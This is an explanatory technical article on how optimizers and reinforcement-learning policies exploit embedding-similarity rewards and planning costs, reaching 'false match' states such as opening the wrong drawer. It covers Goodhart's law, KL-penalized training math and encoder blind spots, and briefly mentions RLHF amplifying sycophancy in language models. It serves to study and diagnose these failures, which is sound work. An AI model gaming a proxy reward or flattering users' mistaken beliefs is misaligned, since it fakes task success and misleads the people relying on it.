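# How optimizers exploit embedding similarity to reach states that only look like the goal

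## How similarity to a goal becomes a reward or a planning cost

Embedding similarity lets a person specify a goal for a machine without writing a rule for success. The person supplies the goal as a sentence, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", or as a picture of the finished scene. A neural network converts the goal and the current camera image into two lists of numbers, and the closeness of the lists serves as the measure of progress. An optimizer, which is any procedure that searches for high scores, then looks for behaviour that brings the lists closer together. This saves a lot of work, since few people could write code that recognizes kneeling from joint angles. But the optimizer may reach a scene that scores well without completing the task.

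### Encoders and embeddings

An encoder is a network that turns an input into a vector, a list of numbers called the input's embedding. Depending on the encoder, an embedding may hold a few hundred numbers or many thousands, and most of them have no meaning that a person could name. The geometry of the embeddings is useful because training places inputs that belong together, by the standard of the training task, near each other.

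CLIP, an OpenAI system that recurs throughout this literature, consists of two encoders, one for images and one for text. Their embeddings have the same length, so a picture can sit next to a sentence in the same space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together on 400 million captioned images from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of N images with their N captions and computes the cosine for every possible pairing:

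cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. The step then adjusts both encoders to raise the cosine of the N real pairs and lower it for the N² − N wrong ones. With the batch size of 32,768 that Radford and colleagues used, there are more than a billion wrong pairings per batch. Writing cᵢⱼ for the cosine between image i and caption j, the loss for image i is

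−log [ exp(cᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cᵢⱼ/τ) ]

and the captions have a matching loss with the roles exchanged. Every step moves a photograph's embedding toward its own caption and away from 32,767 others. Over many batches, pictures and the sentences that describe them end up in neighbouring directions.

"Neighbouring" here means closer than the competing captions. The temperature τ sets how much a small lead counts, and training could lower it to 0.01. At that value, a lead of 0.05 in cosine multiplies the odds in favour of the right caption by about 150, so a slight lead is enough. *ReCAST* (2026), a paper on training image generators with rewards, notes that CLIP-style image and text embeddings occupy separate cones, with cosines crowded into a narrow positive band. A cosine of 0.3 therefore means little without the scores of other pictures against the same sentence.

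The training task also limits what the encoder has to represent. Radford and colleagues first tried to predict the exact words of each caption, found this slow, and switched to the easier problem of picking which whole caption went with which image. An encoder can do this well while ignoring details that seldom distinguish one caption in a batch from another. If such a detail matters to a robot's task but barely changes the embedding, it will also barely change the measured similarity to the goal.

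### A sentence as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a policy (usually a neural network that chooses actions) acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each step, and changes so as to collect more of it. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used CLIP's cosine directly as that number. For a state s and a task sentence l,

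R(s) = cos( text embedding of l, image embedding of the picture of s )

In the simulated humanoid experiment, the text encoder embeds "a humanoid robot kneeling" once, before training starts. The policy then moves the humanoid through episodes of 100 steps, and the program renders a picture of each state and stores it with the action that led there. Once 3,200 pictures have accumulated, the image encoder embeds them all, and each picture's step receives as its reward the cosine similarity between the picture's embedding and the text's. The learning algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, makes 100 updates for every 100 steps of simulation. Each update improves an estimate of the future reward from an action and shifts the policy toward actions with higher estimates. The cycle repeats for 10 million steps.

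Because the reward arrives at every step, the humanoid collects more reward by holding a high-scoring pose than by passing through it. Nothing in the loop checks whether the humanoid is kneeling. Rocamonde and colleagues had a person watch and judge the finished behaviour. This is one form of ground-truth reward, a measure of success that doesn't depend on the encoder.

Some designs transform the cosine before using it as a reward. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) compared the current image with the target sentence and with a set of other goals. They converted the cosines into probabilities with the same kind of formula as CLIP's training loss, and gave a reward of 1 only when the target's probability passed a threshold. This restores the comparison among sentences that a raw cosine leaves out.

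### A picture as a planning cost

A planner does not learn a policy by trial and error. It searches for a good sequence of actions before moving, and for that it needs a world model: a learned model that predicts the embeddings that would follow from a sequence of actions. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, built one on DINOv2, an image encoder that learned from pictures without captions. The goal is a picture of the desired scene. If z_g is its embedding and ẑ_T the embedding that the world model predicts after T steps, the planning cost is the squared distance

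C = ‖ẑ_T − z_g‖²

Later systems use the same scheme with different components. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained the encoder and predictor together from raw pixels and planned with the same squared distance. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes planning on a real robot with the sum of absolute differences instead.

For vectors of length 1, ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v), so minimizing squared distance maximizes cosine similarity. This equivalence fails when lengths vary. *PhyLatent* (2026), an analysis of planning failures in LeWorldModel, points out that the embeddings in that model's cost do not have unit length.

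Most of these planners search with the cross-entropy method (CEM). *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) takes its settings from released planners. With those settings, one search runs as follows.

1. The encoder embeds the current image and the goal image.
2. CEM draws 300 random action sequences, each 25 actions long, from a bell-shaped distribution.
3. The world model predicts the final embedding for each sequence, five actions at a time, and the planner computes its cost.
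4. CEM keeps the 30 sequences with the lowest cost and refits the mean and spread of its distribution to them.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until there have been 30 iterations, and the mean of the last distribution becomes the plan.

That comes to 9,000 predicted futures for one plan. The robot then executes all or part of the plan, takes a new picture and may plan again. Every cost in the search is computed from a prediction, before the robot moves. The world model takes its own outputs as input, and Maes and colleagues note that its errors accumulate as the horizon grows. The rollout error is the difference between the predicted embedding and the embedding of the scene the robot actually reaches. The humanoid's cosine reward has no rollout error, because the encoder scores pictures of states that occurred in the simulator.

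### False matches

A false match is a state that scores as close to the goal although the intended outcome has not happened. In an example from *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a robot told to open the middle drawer opens the upper one and scores about as high as if it had opened the correct one. The scorer, Robometer, is a visual reward model, a network trained to score a robot's execution from images and an instruction, rather than a cosine between two embeddings. But the error has the same form, because an image of an arm pulling open a drawer looks like the instructed outcome, and opening the wrong drawer barely lowers the score.

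A false match may do little harm if nothing is searching for it. But an optimizer tries thousands of alternatives and keeps whatever scores best, which can include false matches. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### Why a good score can accompany failure

When an optimizer scores well but fails the task, there are at least four possible explanations, and they require different fixes. The optimizer "hacking" the encoder is only one of them, though people often describe every such case that way.

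**The encoder can rate the wrong state too highly.** Researchers can check for this without a world model. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) describes rendering a ball at every permitted position in two navigation tasks and comparing each image's embedding with that of the goal. Far from the goal, the cost could favour a similar-looking spot on the other side of a wall. Coarse embeddings have a similar effect. Hara and Suzuki (2026), in *Supervise What Decides Success*, used linear regression to try to recover the position of a robot's hand from embeddings. On a cube-stacking task, the median error was between 2.1 and 4.0 cm across four encoders, and success required the hand to be within 2 cm. A better readout than linear regression might recover more, but the result makes it doubtful that plain embedding distance could separate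 a near miss from a success.

**The world model mispredicts what the actions lead to.** This can happen even when the encoder may be working correctly. In the Wall task, where an agent must go through a door into another room, Tian and colleagues found that the model underestimated by half how far an action moves the agent, because the positions stored in its training data disagreed with the images. As a result, CEM chose actions that were too large. The predicted cost fell through all 30 iterations, but the cost of the scene actually reached began to rise after the eleventh. Comparing the two costs reveals the model's error, since the encoder correctly placed the scene actually reached far from the goal.

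**The sentence or picture does not match the intended goal.** Rocamonde and colleagues warn that a reward will be wrong if the text leaves out part of what the person intends. The sentence for their kneeling task was "a humanoid robot kneeling", but the person judging the results required both knees on the floor and disqualified a humanoid that was losing its balance or kneeling in the air. Even a perfect encoder could not have inferred these criteria from the sentence. Goal images tend to specify too much, because they fix everything in view, including incidental details such as the position of the robot's arm.

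**The score is too flat to learn from.** Because CLIP's cosine similarities fall in a narrow range, a state that accomplishes nothing can still earn most of the reward for reaching the goal, and the remaining difference may be too small or erratic to guide learning. Rocamonde and colleagues found a version of this problem in MountainCar, a standard task in which a car must reach the top of a hill. With the default cartoon-like graphics, the reward peaked in roughly the right place but had a poor shape elsewhere, and they could not train a successful agent. They succeeded after using realistic textures and adjusting the reward. *SOLE-R1* (2026), a study of video-based rewards for robots, separates failures in which the reward model wrongly detected success from those in which it correctly detected none but gave a signal that was too flat or noisy. Distances between images can also flatten.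 *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) reports that in one latent world model, the squared distance levels off far from the goal and then starts to fall, so moving farther away lowers the cost.

Planning can also fail when the score is accurate but the search misses a good plan. In *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) changed only how CEM draws its samples, and failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes. Their count of search errors also includes plans that the model overrates outside its training range, so the drop is not entirely due to finding plans the search had missed. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the encoder is at fault when planning fails.

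### Comparing the state reached with a true goal state

To test whether the encoder is at fault, we can use it to score two states against the same goal, the state the optimizer reached and a state in which the task is truly done. If the failed state scores as high or higher, the encoder is at fault because its scores do not favor the completed task. If the completed state scores clearly higher, the encoder ranked the two correctly and the fault lies in the world model, the shape of the score or the search.

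When the goal is an image, no state can be closer to it than the image itself, which has zero distance from itself. The state the optimizer reached should therefore be compared with other successful states, such as one with the object in place and the arm a little to one side. When the goal is a sentence, a tie in similarity between the reached state and a successful one does not by itself show that the sentence described the goal well. If the reached state satisfies the sentence, the sentence described the goal poorly.

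Luo and colleagues report the comparison for their drawer task, using attempts by a policy that had not yet been trained against Robometer. Attempts that opened the wrong drawer scored 0.61 on average, nearly as high as successes (0.64) and well above the average for all attempts (0.32). With a different drawer layout and a policy that had some earlier training on learned rewards, attempts that opened the wrong drawer scored higher than successes, at 0.70 versus 0.63.

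Many studies do not report how the embedding model scores goal and non-goal states. Rocamonde and colleagues show these scores for kneeling, which the humanoid learned, but not for the poses it failed to learn. They suspect that CLIP cannot distinguish crossed arms from ordinary standing, and that standing on one leg may be physically impossible for a humanoid with round feet. Placing the humanoid in each pose by hand and scoring an image of it would have helped considerably to separate these two problems. Baumli and colleagues report a systematic gap between CLIP's reward and the ground truth, although they saw no case within their training budget in which the true reward fell while CLIP's kept rising. They also measured CLIP's accuracy on a fixed set of recorded trajectories, but neither the gap nor the accuracy identifies the states in which the trained agents were rewarded without reaching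 the goal.

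## Why maximizing a similarity score favours its errors

For any goal, an encoder places a set of scenes at or near the goal's embedding. Some complete the task and others are false matches. The score depends only on the embedding, so two scenes with the same embedding get the same score, and searching longer will not separate them. Every encoder merges scenes like this because it discards most of its input. A 224-by-224-pixel colour image contains 150,528 numbers. An encoder may reduce these to a few hundred, and cosine similarity then reduces those to one.

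Merging scenes does no harm when they differ only in, say, their lighting. But if the merged scenes include both successes and false matches, the score can't separate them, and the optimizer usually ends up with whichever is easiest to reach.

Suppose a false match ties with the completed task for the best score, but one random action sequence in 20 leads to the false match and only one in 1,000 completes the task. In the first 300 sequences that a CEM planner draws, about 15 will end in the false match, and the chance that at least one will complete the task is only 26%. The planner then refits its sampling distribution to the best 30 sequences, about half of which are false matches. The next batch will probably contain more false matches, even though they score no higher than a success.

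Reinforcement learning has the same tendency, because a policy can only build on behaviour it has tried. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, trained agents on similarity rewards in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The agents tended to settle on the easiest actions that earned a reward, such as moving in a certain direction, and to neglect actions that required timing.

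### Excessive invariance and excessive sensitivity

An encoder can respond too little or too much to a change in the scene. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) defines both errors for image classifiers by comparing the network with an "oracle", such as a person, whose judgement counts as correct. A network is excessively invariant if its output stays the same when the oracle sees different content. It is excessively sensitive if its output changes when the oracle sees no relevant change, for example when the pixels change too little to notice.

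Excessive sensitivity was already well known, so Jacobsen and colleagues set out to show how far invariance can go. They built a classifier that preserves all the information in a picture until its last step, when it bases its answer on 1,000 numbers, one for each category in the ImageNet photograph collection, and ignores the rest. The network can also run backwards, so they combined the 1,000 numbers from one photograph with the ignored numbers from another and computed the corresponding picture. It looked like the second photograph, but the classifier gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first.

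The classifier's top answer was wrong for 29.5% of test photographs, similar to the 30.4% for ResNet18, a standard network. Jacobsen and colleagues also approximately reproduced the effect in ResNet152, an ordinary network that cannot be run backwards, by adjusting pixels until its outputs matched.

High accuracy offers little protection against an optimizer that exploits a network's errors. In a toy task, a network had to tell whether a point in 100-dimensional space lay on a sphere of radius 1 or a sphere of radius 10. It reached 100% accuracy, yet Jacobsen and colleagues could move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's prediction. They partly blame cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, because a few highly predictive features are enough to minimize it, so the network has no reason to represent everything that distinguishes one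 category from another. CLIP's training loss is also a cross-entropy, with captions in place of categories, so the same reasoning should apply to CLIP, although the experiment predates it.

A false match can come from either invariance or sensitivity. In the case of invariance, the optimizer can start from the completed task and change something that matters without moving the embedding. In the case of sensitivity, it can start from an ordinary failure and make a trivial change that moves the embedding to the goal. Which error an optimizer is likely to exploit depends on what it controls. A procedure that edits pixels can exploit sensitivity directly, but a robot can only move itself and the objects around it, so it is more likely to find false matches that come from invariance.

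Fixing one error can also worsen the other. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen (2019) found that classifiers trained to withstand small pixel changes were more vulnerable to changes in content than undefended classifiers. Training a network to ignore small changes can teach it to ignore some that matter.

### Two forms of Goodhart's law

So far, the problem has been that the score cannot distinguish a success from a false match. Goodhart's law covers cases where errors raise the score. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimizing a proxy can break its relationship with the goal. The causal form involves interventions and the adversarial form involves other agents, but the regressional and extremal forms require only that someone select states with high scores.

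Regressional Goodhart is the simpler of these. Let the score be

M = G + ε

where G is true progress and ε is random error. In an encoder, ε would include anything irrelevant that brings the embedding closer to the goal's, such as the position of the robot's arm. A state with a very high M probably has a high G, but it probably also has a high ε. If G and ε are independent and follow normal distributions centred on zero, the expected progress of a state with score m is

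m × σ_G² / (σ_G² + σ_ε²)

where the σ² terms are the variances of progress and error. If the two variances are equal, only half of a high score is real progress. Manheim and Garrabrant write that no inexact measure can avoid this effect. It is fairly benign, though, because a higher score still means more progress on average.

That changes if very large errors are more common than very large successes. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same equation and finds only a weak Goodhart effect when errors are normally distributed. But if the errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, score and goal are negatively correlated among the highest-scoring states. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes optimization going from useful to useless to harmful as the error's tail grows heavier.

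These results concern unbounded quantities, so they don't carry over exactly to cosine similarity, which can't exceed 1. The analogous question for a similarity score is whether the highest scores come from successes or errors.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization reaches states unlike those in which the score tracked the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. First, the score may be a simplification that is accurate only for ordinary states. For example, an encoder trained on photographs of people may have learned nothing reliable about the contortions a simulated humanoid can produce. Second, the relationship between the score and the goal may differ from one region to another. Distance to a goal image, for instance, can be a good guide within a room but misleading across a wall. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between regressional and extremal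 Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes the extremal form as harder to anticipate.

In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a system produces three outcomes, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The third outcome is the worst but has the highest score. Because it is rare, the correlation between score and quality before optimization is still about 0.88.

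Suppose an optimizer draws several outcomes and keeps the one with the highest score. The average quality is 0.74 with one draw and rises to 0.84 with five, because the optimizer usually finds the best outcome and seldom draws the worst, which is rare. With 100 draws, the average falls to 0.47 because the rare outcome has probably turned up at least once. A test with five draws would make the reward model look safe to optimize.

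Average error has the same weakness as a test of a reward model. Fluri and colleagues (2025) showed that low prediction error does not guarantee low regret, which is the gap between the best achievable true reward and the true reward the optimized policy obtains. Suppose a reward model is exactly right except on the 2% of attempts that are false matches, which it scores 1.0 instead of 0.4. Its average error is only 0.012. But if the best achievable true reward is 0.9, an optimizer that always picks a false match has a regret of 0.5.

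### How reward changes the frequency of each outcome

Most training stops short of picking the top-scoring outcome every time. A common method penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting behaviour, and in this case we can calculate how often each outcome will occur. Let π₀(x) be the starting probability of outcome x, π(x) its probability after training, and r(x) its reward. Training maximizes

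J(π) = E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E_π[r] is the average reward and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(x) log [ π(x) / π₀(x) ]

A large β makes change expensive and a small β permits strong optimization. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, discuss this objective for language models, but the mathematics applies to any set of outcomes. The best possible policy is

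π\*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) also sets out, takes one substitution. Solving the definition of π\* for π₀ and inserting the result into the objective gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second term is zero when π = π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* maximizes J.

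Training therefore multiplies each outcome's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results so they sum to 1. Korbak and colleagues note that without the penalty, all the probability goes to the outcome with the highest reward, or to several if they tie.

In this example, a robot initially succeeds in 10% of attempts, produces a false match in 10% and fails in some other way in 80%. Successes score 0.8 and other failures score 0.2. The table shows the formula's results when a false match scores slightly below a success and when it scores slightly above.

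| Score of false match | β | Success | False match | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | Before training | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| 0.70 | 0.5 | 24% | 19% | 57% |
| 0.70 | 0.1 | 72% | 27% | 1% |
| 0.70 | 0.02 | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 0.5 | 22% | 24% | 53% |
| 0.85 | 0.1 | 37% | 62% | 1% |
| 0.85 | 0.02 | 8% | 92% | 0% |

When the false match scores 0.85, it wins out over real successes, and stronger optimization makes the problem worse, as in the familiar picture of reward hacking. When it scores 0.70, it eventually loses out to them but first becomes much more common. Its share peaks at about 31%, three times its starting level, when β is near 0.16, even though the reward correctly ranks every success above it. Over the same range, the success rate rises from 10% to 57%, so someone who monitored only that rate might conclude that the reward was working.

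The reason is that an outcome doesn't have to beat success to grow. It only has to beat the average. As optimization becomes stronger, the rate of change of an outcome's probability p is

dp / d(1/β) = p × (its reward − the current average reward)

In this example, the average starts at 0.31 because most attempts are low-scoring failures, so an outcome that scores 0.70 becomes more common at first. It becomes less common only once the average passes 0.70. Luo and colleagues apply the rule at the start of training to predict which failures training will amplify. Their drawer task fits the pattern, because attempts that opened the wrong drawer scored just below successes but far above the average.

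The score a false match must beat depends on which outcomes the policy can trade for one another. If a robot always picks up one of two cubes and can only change which one, picking up the wrong cube more often means picking up the right one less often. The false match then has to score higher than success to become more common.

Average scores can also mislead when optimization is strong. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) used the same formula to study why language models become more inclined to agree with users' mistaken beliefs. They proved that a behaviour becomes more common exactly when its average value of exp(r/β) exceeds that of the alternatives. This reduces to comparing average rewards when optimization is weak, but a few very high scores can dominate the comparison when it is strong.

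Suppose the false matches in the table still average 0.70, but half of them score 0.50 and half 0.90. At β = 0.5, false matches rise only from 19% to 21% of attempts. At β = 0.1, they rise from 27% to 58%, and successes fall from 72% to 42%. A report that gave only the average score of each outcome would not show this difference.

Shapira and colleagues also show that the size of the change depends on how common the behaviour was at the start. In the formula, an outcome with zero starting probability stays at zero whatever its reward. But full fine-tuning also creates behaviour that the starting policy lacked, so Luo and colleagues call the formula a first-order description of it. The formula therefore works best for predicting the growth of false matches that already occur, and is little use for predicting those that a policy might discover later.

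The penalty has another weakness, but it doesn't affect plain cosine rewards. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) describes "catastrophic Goodhart", in which the measured reward can grow without limit while the policy stays within any chosen KL divergence of its starting point. This requires a reward distribution in which larger values become rare only slowly. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so neither can its average. But optimizing a bounded reward can still make most of a policy's attempts false matches, as the table shows.

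### Choosing one plan from many candidates

The planners that minimize distance to a goal image have no starting policy to stay close to, and both the encoder and the world model can lead them astray. Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, proved a bound that separates the two sources of error. (JEPA, for joint-embedding predictive architecture, is the family of models that includes LeWorldModel.)

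Take M candidate plans from the same starting point. Each one, if executed, would leave the scene at some true distance from the goal, for instance in the position of an object. The excess is the squared true distance for the plan with the lowest predicted cost, minus the smallest squared true distance among all the candidates. Hu and colleagues show that

excess ≤ 2 s_q √( M (1 − ρ) ) + (2 s_q / s_z) (2 C_z C_roll + C_roll²)

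The symbols have the following meanings:

- ρ is the correlation, across the candidates, between squared true distance and squared latent distance, with the latent distance taken from the scenes actually reached.
- s_q and s_z are the standard deviations of the squared true distances and squared latent distances.
- C_roll is the largest rollout error among the candidates.
- C_z is the largest latent distance between the goal and a scene actually reached.

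The first term covers the encoder and is zero when the encoder's distances correlate perfectly with true distances (ρ = 1). The second term covers the world model and is zero when every prediction is exact. If both terms are zero, the planner picks the best available candidate, but the bound does not guarantee that any candidate is good.

The first term shrinks slowly as the encoder improves. At their largest planning budget, Hu and colleagues use 300 candidates at a time. Even with a correlation of 0.99, the term is then 2√(300 × 0.01), or about 3.5 standard deviations of the squared true distance. If those squared distances followed a normal distribution, the best of 300 would typically be just under 3 standard deviations better than average, so an excess of 3.5 would mean choosing a plan worse than average.

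This is an upper bound, not a prediction. It allows for the worst case, in which all the disagreement between the two distances falls on two candidates: the one the planner chose and the one it should have chosen. Disagreement spread evenly over all 300 candidates would do much less damage.

Embedding distance can correlate well with true distance overall and still be badly wrong for a few candidates. Suppose an encoder orders 299 candidates perfectly but places one mediocre candidate 2.4 standard deviations too close to the goal. The correlation between embedding distance and true distance is still about 0.99. Because the planner picks the candidate that appears closest to the goal, it is quite likely to pick one with such an error, so a high overall correlation is little assurance that the chosen candidate is close to the goal.

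CEM also draws new candidates after each refit, and the bound applies to each set separately. A correlation measured on the first, widely scattered set may not hold for the last set, where most candidates resemble each other and small errors matter more.

Hu and colleagues also show that an encoder can represent the task perfectly and still give a planner a poor cost function. They construct an embedding in which a few coordinates hold the true state at a very small scale and the rest hold unrelated information at full scale. A linear decoder can recover the state exactly by scaling those few coordinates back up, but the other coordinates account for almost all of the distance between embeddings. With 192 coordinates, two of which record an object's position at a tenth of the scale of the rest, the correlation between squared latent distance and squared true distance is only about 0.001.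 Being able to recover the object's position from an embedding therefore doesn't show that a planner's cost function will respond when the object moves.

### Whether false rewards do more harm than missing ones

A similarity reward errs when it rewards behaviour that does not fulfil the instruction (a false positive) or fails to reward behaviour that does (a false negative). Huang and colleagues argue that false positives harm learning more than false negatives do for agents that receive similarity rewards for following a list of instructions on the way to a distant goal. Their argument builds on work by Cheng and colleagues (2021) on heuristics in reinforcement learning.

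1. The environment gives a reward of 1 at the final goal and nothing before it. Future rewards count for less, by a factor γ per step, so a state k steps from the goal is worth γᵏ.
2. Each instruction corresponds to definite intermediate states. This lets Huang and colleagues treat the similarity reward as a heuristic, meaning an estimate of how much future reward is available from the current state.
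3. A false positive makes this estimate too high. The agent receives credit for an instruction it hasn't carried out and will eventually have to go back. With γ = 0.95, a state that appears to be 10 steps from the goal is worth 0.60. If the agent really needs 30 steps, it is worth 0.21.
4. A heuristic is pessimistic if looking one step ahead never gives a lower value than the heuristic's own estimate. A single overestimate can violate this condition, even if the estimates for all the following states are cautious.
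5. A pessimistic heuristic limits the damage. The gap between the best policy and the one the agent learns has two components: regret, which is the learning algorithm's failure to maximize the modified rewards, and bias, which comes from using modified rewards at all. Cheng and colleagues bound the bias with two terms. One grows when the heuristic underrates states that the best policy would visit. The other grows when the heuristic overrates states that the current policy visits, and for a pessimistic heuristic it is never above zero.

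Huang and colleagues conclude that false negatives keep the bias below a known limit, while false positives can remove that limit. They also describe a feedback loop in which the policy visits overrated states more often because they are overrated, which increases the term for those states.

The feedback loop is plausible and resembles what happens when a planner refits to false matches, but the proof supports a weaker claim than the conclusion. Underrating states raises the other term in the bound, so false negatives do harm too, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the formula does not show at a glance which error is worse. They argue informally that no closed-form limit is available for overestimates. Without such a limit, the damage could be large, but it may not usually be. A higher upper bound on the gap also does not prove that an agent learns more slowly.

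Huang and colleagues also concede that some readers might consider the second premise strong, and that they have no rigorous account of why the theory extends to rewards that depend on an agent's history. Their tasks have extremely sparse rewards, which may exaggerate the effect of false positives, and they accept that rewarding partly correct behaviour can sometimes help an agent explore. But when they tested the conclusion by training agents, false rewards did more damage than missing ones.

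The third premise also limits the argument to agents that can later earn a true reward. An agent that must complete every instruction to reach the goal loses time when it receives false credit. The humanoid that learned to kneel from CLIP's cosine similarity had no such goal. A false match need not delay an agent like that, because nothing in its training would require it to go back and correct the error.

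The formula for KL-penalized training suggests a simpler reason to expect false positives to matter more. The robot in the earlier example starts with 10% successes and 10% false matches, with β at 0.1. If the reward for half of the successes drops from 0.8 to 0.2, the same score as every failure, including the false matches, successes still rise to 96% of attempts, because the policy can learn from the other half. If all the successes score 0.2 and the false matches score 0.7, the false matches rise to 94%. False negatives do little harm while some successes still score well above the failures, but they do great harm when a false match scores higher than the missed successes.

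## What encoders fail to register when nothing is optimized against them

Researchers can look for an encoder's blind spots without running an optimizer, by giving it fixed photographs, captions or recorded clips. A blind spot is a difference between scenes that matters to a task but barely changes the embedding.

### Photographs that CLIP barely tells apart

Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, searched for blind spots in CLIP by comparing it with DINOv2. They used both encoders to embed photographs from ImageNet and from LAION-Aesthetics, a collection of web images. They kept pairs whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, and called them CLIP-blind pairs. They used DINOv2 to measure visual difference because it was trained without captions and tends to preserve more detail. If two images look very different but have almost the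 same CLIP embedding, CLIP must have encoded at least one of them ambiguously.

Tong and colleagues then inspected pairs by hand and wrote 300 simple questions about 150 of them, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. The language model GPT-4 sorted the questions into nine visual patterns, including orientation, counting and the relative positions of objects.

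The effect of a blind pair on a similarity score depends on whether the goal is a picture or a sentence. If the goal is one image of the pair, the other scores above 0.95, because the score is the cosine between them. If the goal is a sentence, the two images could still score differently. Two embeddings of length 1 with a cosine of 0.95 are √(2 − 2 × 0.95), or about 0.32, apart, and their cosines with a sentence can differ by up to that much. That would be a very large difference for CLIP, whose image-text cosines fall in a narrow band. Few sentence embeddings will point exactly along the direction in which the two images differ, so the real difference is usually much smaller. Finding out whether it is large enough to tell the images apart requires testing them with captions.

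Tong and colleagues built such a test, called MMVP-VLM. It has 135 pairs of images, 15 for each of the nine patterns, with a short caption for each image. An encoder gets a pair right only if it matches both captions to the correct images, so random guessing would succeed on 25% of pairs. An encoder can easily do worse, because two captions that differ by only a word or two may both score higher with the same image.

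The original CLIP scores 19%, worse than SigLIP and DFN, two later encoders of the same type, which score 38% and 39%. In *Guiding Diffusion-based Reconstruction with Contrastive Signals for Balanced Visual Representation*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) compare encoders and report a highest score of 43%, for a version of SigLIP that they retrained to capture more detail. The table shows how many of the 15 pairs each encoder got right.

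| Pattern | CLIP (ViT-L-14) | SigLIP | DFN | SigLIP, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation and direction | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Presence of specific features | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| State and condition | 3 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Quantity and count | 3 | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| Positional and relational context | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Color and appearance | 8 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Structural and physical characteristics | 3 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
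| Text | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Viewpoint and perspective | 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| All 135 pairs | 19% | 38% | 39% | 43% |

Newer measurements of the original CLIP are similar. *Revisiting Visual Representation Enhancement of VLMs via Kernel Canonical Correlation Analysis* (October 2026) reports 17.8% for the original model, or 24 pairs instead of 26, and 25.9% after fine-tuning with DINOv2 as a guide.

Encoders do worst on patterns that matter for robotics, where many tasks consist of turning an object to face the right way or putting it in the right place relative to another. None of the encoders that Tong and colleagues or Han and colleagues compared, retrained or not, got more than 4 of the 15 orientation pairs right.

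Differences within a row are less reliable. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) points out that one pair changes a pattern's score by 6.67 percentage points, and advises against interpreting the patterns individually. Tong and colleagues concluded that larger networks and more training data help with only two patterns, colour and state. But SigLIP and DFN also do much better than CLIP on viewpoint, and 15 pairs per pattern are too few to tell exactly which patterns improve. It is safer to conclude that scale alone does not solve the problem, since the largest encoder tested, with 5 billion parameters, scored 33%, below SigLIP with 0.9 billion. Higher ImageNet classification accuracy did not reliably predict a higher score either. A higher-resolution version of DFN was one percentage point better on ImageNet but 4.5 points worse on the blind pairs.

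How Tong and colleagues selected the pairs also affects the scores. They searched for pairs that one particular CLIP model confuses, so that model was bound to do badly, and later encoders may score higher partly because they weren't the target. The search can't find differences that DINOv2 also misses. It is also weak evidence of how common confusion is, because a collection of a million photographs contains about 500 billion pairs, and even an encoder that almost never confused two images would produce enough blind pairs for a benchmark.

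Generating images from an embedding is another way to examine what it leaves out. *un2CLIP* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a generator whose only information about the original image is its CLIP embedding. The generator can produce several images from the same embedding, and features that the embedding doesn't specify may differ from the original. In the paper's examples, images generated from the original CLIP's embeddings got an object's orientation or position wrong, and fine-tuning the encoder corrected this. These are a few chosen examples, and a generator could also fail to use information that the embedding contains. But they suggest the same weaknesses as the caption test, without involving captions.

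Language models that take in images through CLIP can inherit these weaknesses. Tong and colleagues found that two such models, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, did badly on the same patterns as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7 across the nine patterns. A language model that judges whether a robot has succeeded could therefore share a blind spot with its image encoder.

### Which object has which colour

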